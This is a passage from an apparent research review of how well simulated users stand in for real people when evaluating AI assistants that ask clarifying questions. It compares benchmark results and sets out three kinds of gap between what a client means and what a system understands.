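In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) compared agents' scores on retail tasks when the users were simulated and when they were people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. With simulated users, agents scored lower on hard tasks and higher on moderately difficult ones than they did with people. Simulated users were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Changing only the model that simulated the user shifted the success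 rate by up to nine points.

A nine-point shift is larger than the 2.3 points that plain asking added on WebShop but smaller than the 17.7 points it added on the retail tasks. A comparison between two methods can still be sound when both scores are off, because every method in Drift-Bench++ faced the same simulated users. The comparison is less reliable when one method suits a certain kind of user better than another method does.

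Even within Drift-Bench++, success depends on the type of user. The standard user is "rational", but Zhang and colleagues also tested four other types. With plain asking, agents succeeded on 77.3% of retail tasks for "dependent" users, who reveal more in each answer and have more patience, and on 41.3% for "avoidant" users, who refuse half of the questions they could answer. That 36-point gap is twice the gain from asking. The five types were designed to put agents under different kinds of pressure, and nobody knows how common each is among real users.

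The danger is greater in training, because an assistant can learn habits that only work on the simulator. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which had 451 people take the simulator's place on 165 tasks, warns that unrealistic simulated users could push agents in the wrong direction. The image assistant is a reassuring case because it learned entirely from simulated users and still helped real people, though the benefit was smaller. Training improved the similarity scores by at least 0.040 in simulation, while the largest improvement with people was 0.034, even after the researchers adjusted that figure for the number of questions answered.

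People also answered fewer questions when the questions were better, which the simulation hadn't predicted. The simulated users' patience didn't depend on what the assistant asked. Pranav and colleagues suggest that people stop answering once they feel they have said enough.

### When the two sides mean different things

None of these experiments directly tests the client's problem. In Drift-Bench++, "fit my budget" means a limit of $20, and in the image study every hidden detail comes with a yes-or-no check. A vague word in these tests therefore stands for a fact that the simulated user can supply when asked. The client can't supply such a fact about "appealing" until she works out which qualities matter to her and how she would trade one against another.

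| Gap | What a direct question can achieve | Who has tested exchanges that close it |
|---|---|---|
| A missing fact | The person usually knows the answer | Pranav and colleagues, with 76 people |
| A changed goal | The person can answer if the system asks again | Zhang and colleagues, with simulated users |
| A different meaning | The answer helps only if the question touches the quality on which they differ | Nobody directly |

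Some of the evidence should apply to the client's request. If the client and the system differ only on the amount of text, then "one line of text" is a detail like the colour of a car, and an assistant that is good at finding hidden details could find it. The evidence is weaker when they differ on priorities or on the broader framing, because the image study scored each detail separately and, in its main results, weighted them equally. An assistant could score well on that measure without learning that the client would give up the pictures to keep the lettering large.

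The closest trials with real users are by Wen, Gmeiner, Kim and their colleagues, in which people judged how well a system had helped them with their own images, slides and writing. They rated the new systems higher for images and slides, but barely higher for writing.

These trials used subjective requests, but they tested whole systems. A person who picked a mountain for a hiking icon may have corrected a misunderstanding, supplied a detail she had forgotten or found an idea she liked. Nobody recorded how the person and the system each understood a concept before the exchange and then checked whether those understandings had moved closer together. Ratings from the same session can also miss the false satisfaction that Jo and colleagues describe.

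Differing meanings are therefore the least tested of the three gaps, although the alignment framework is meant to address them. Subramonyam and colleagues report no trial of the framework, and nobody has yet shown that a person who uses its repair moves gets a better poster than one who types "less text, bolder shapes" and tries again.
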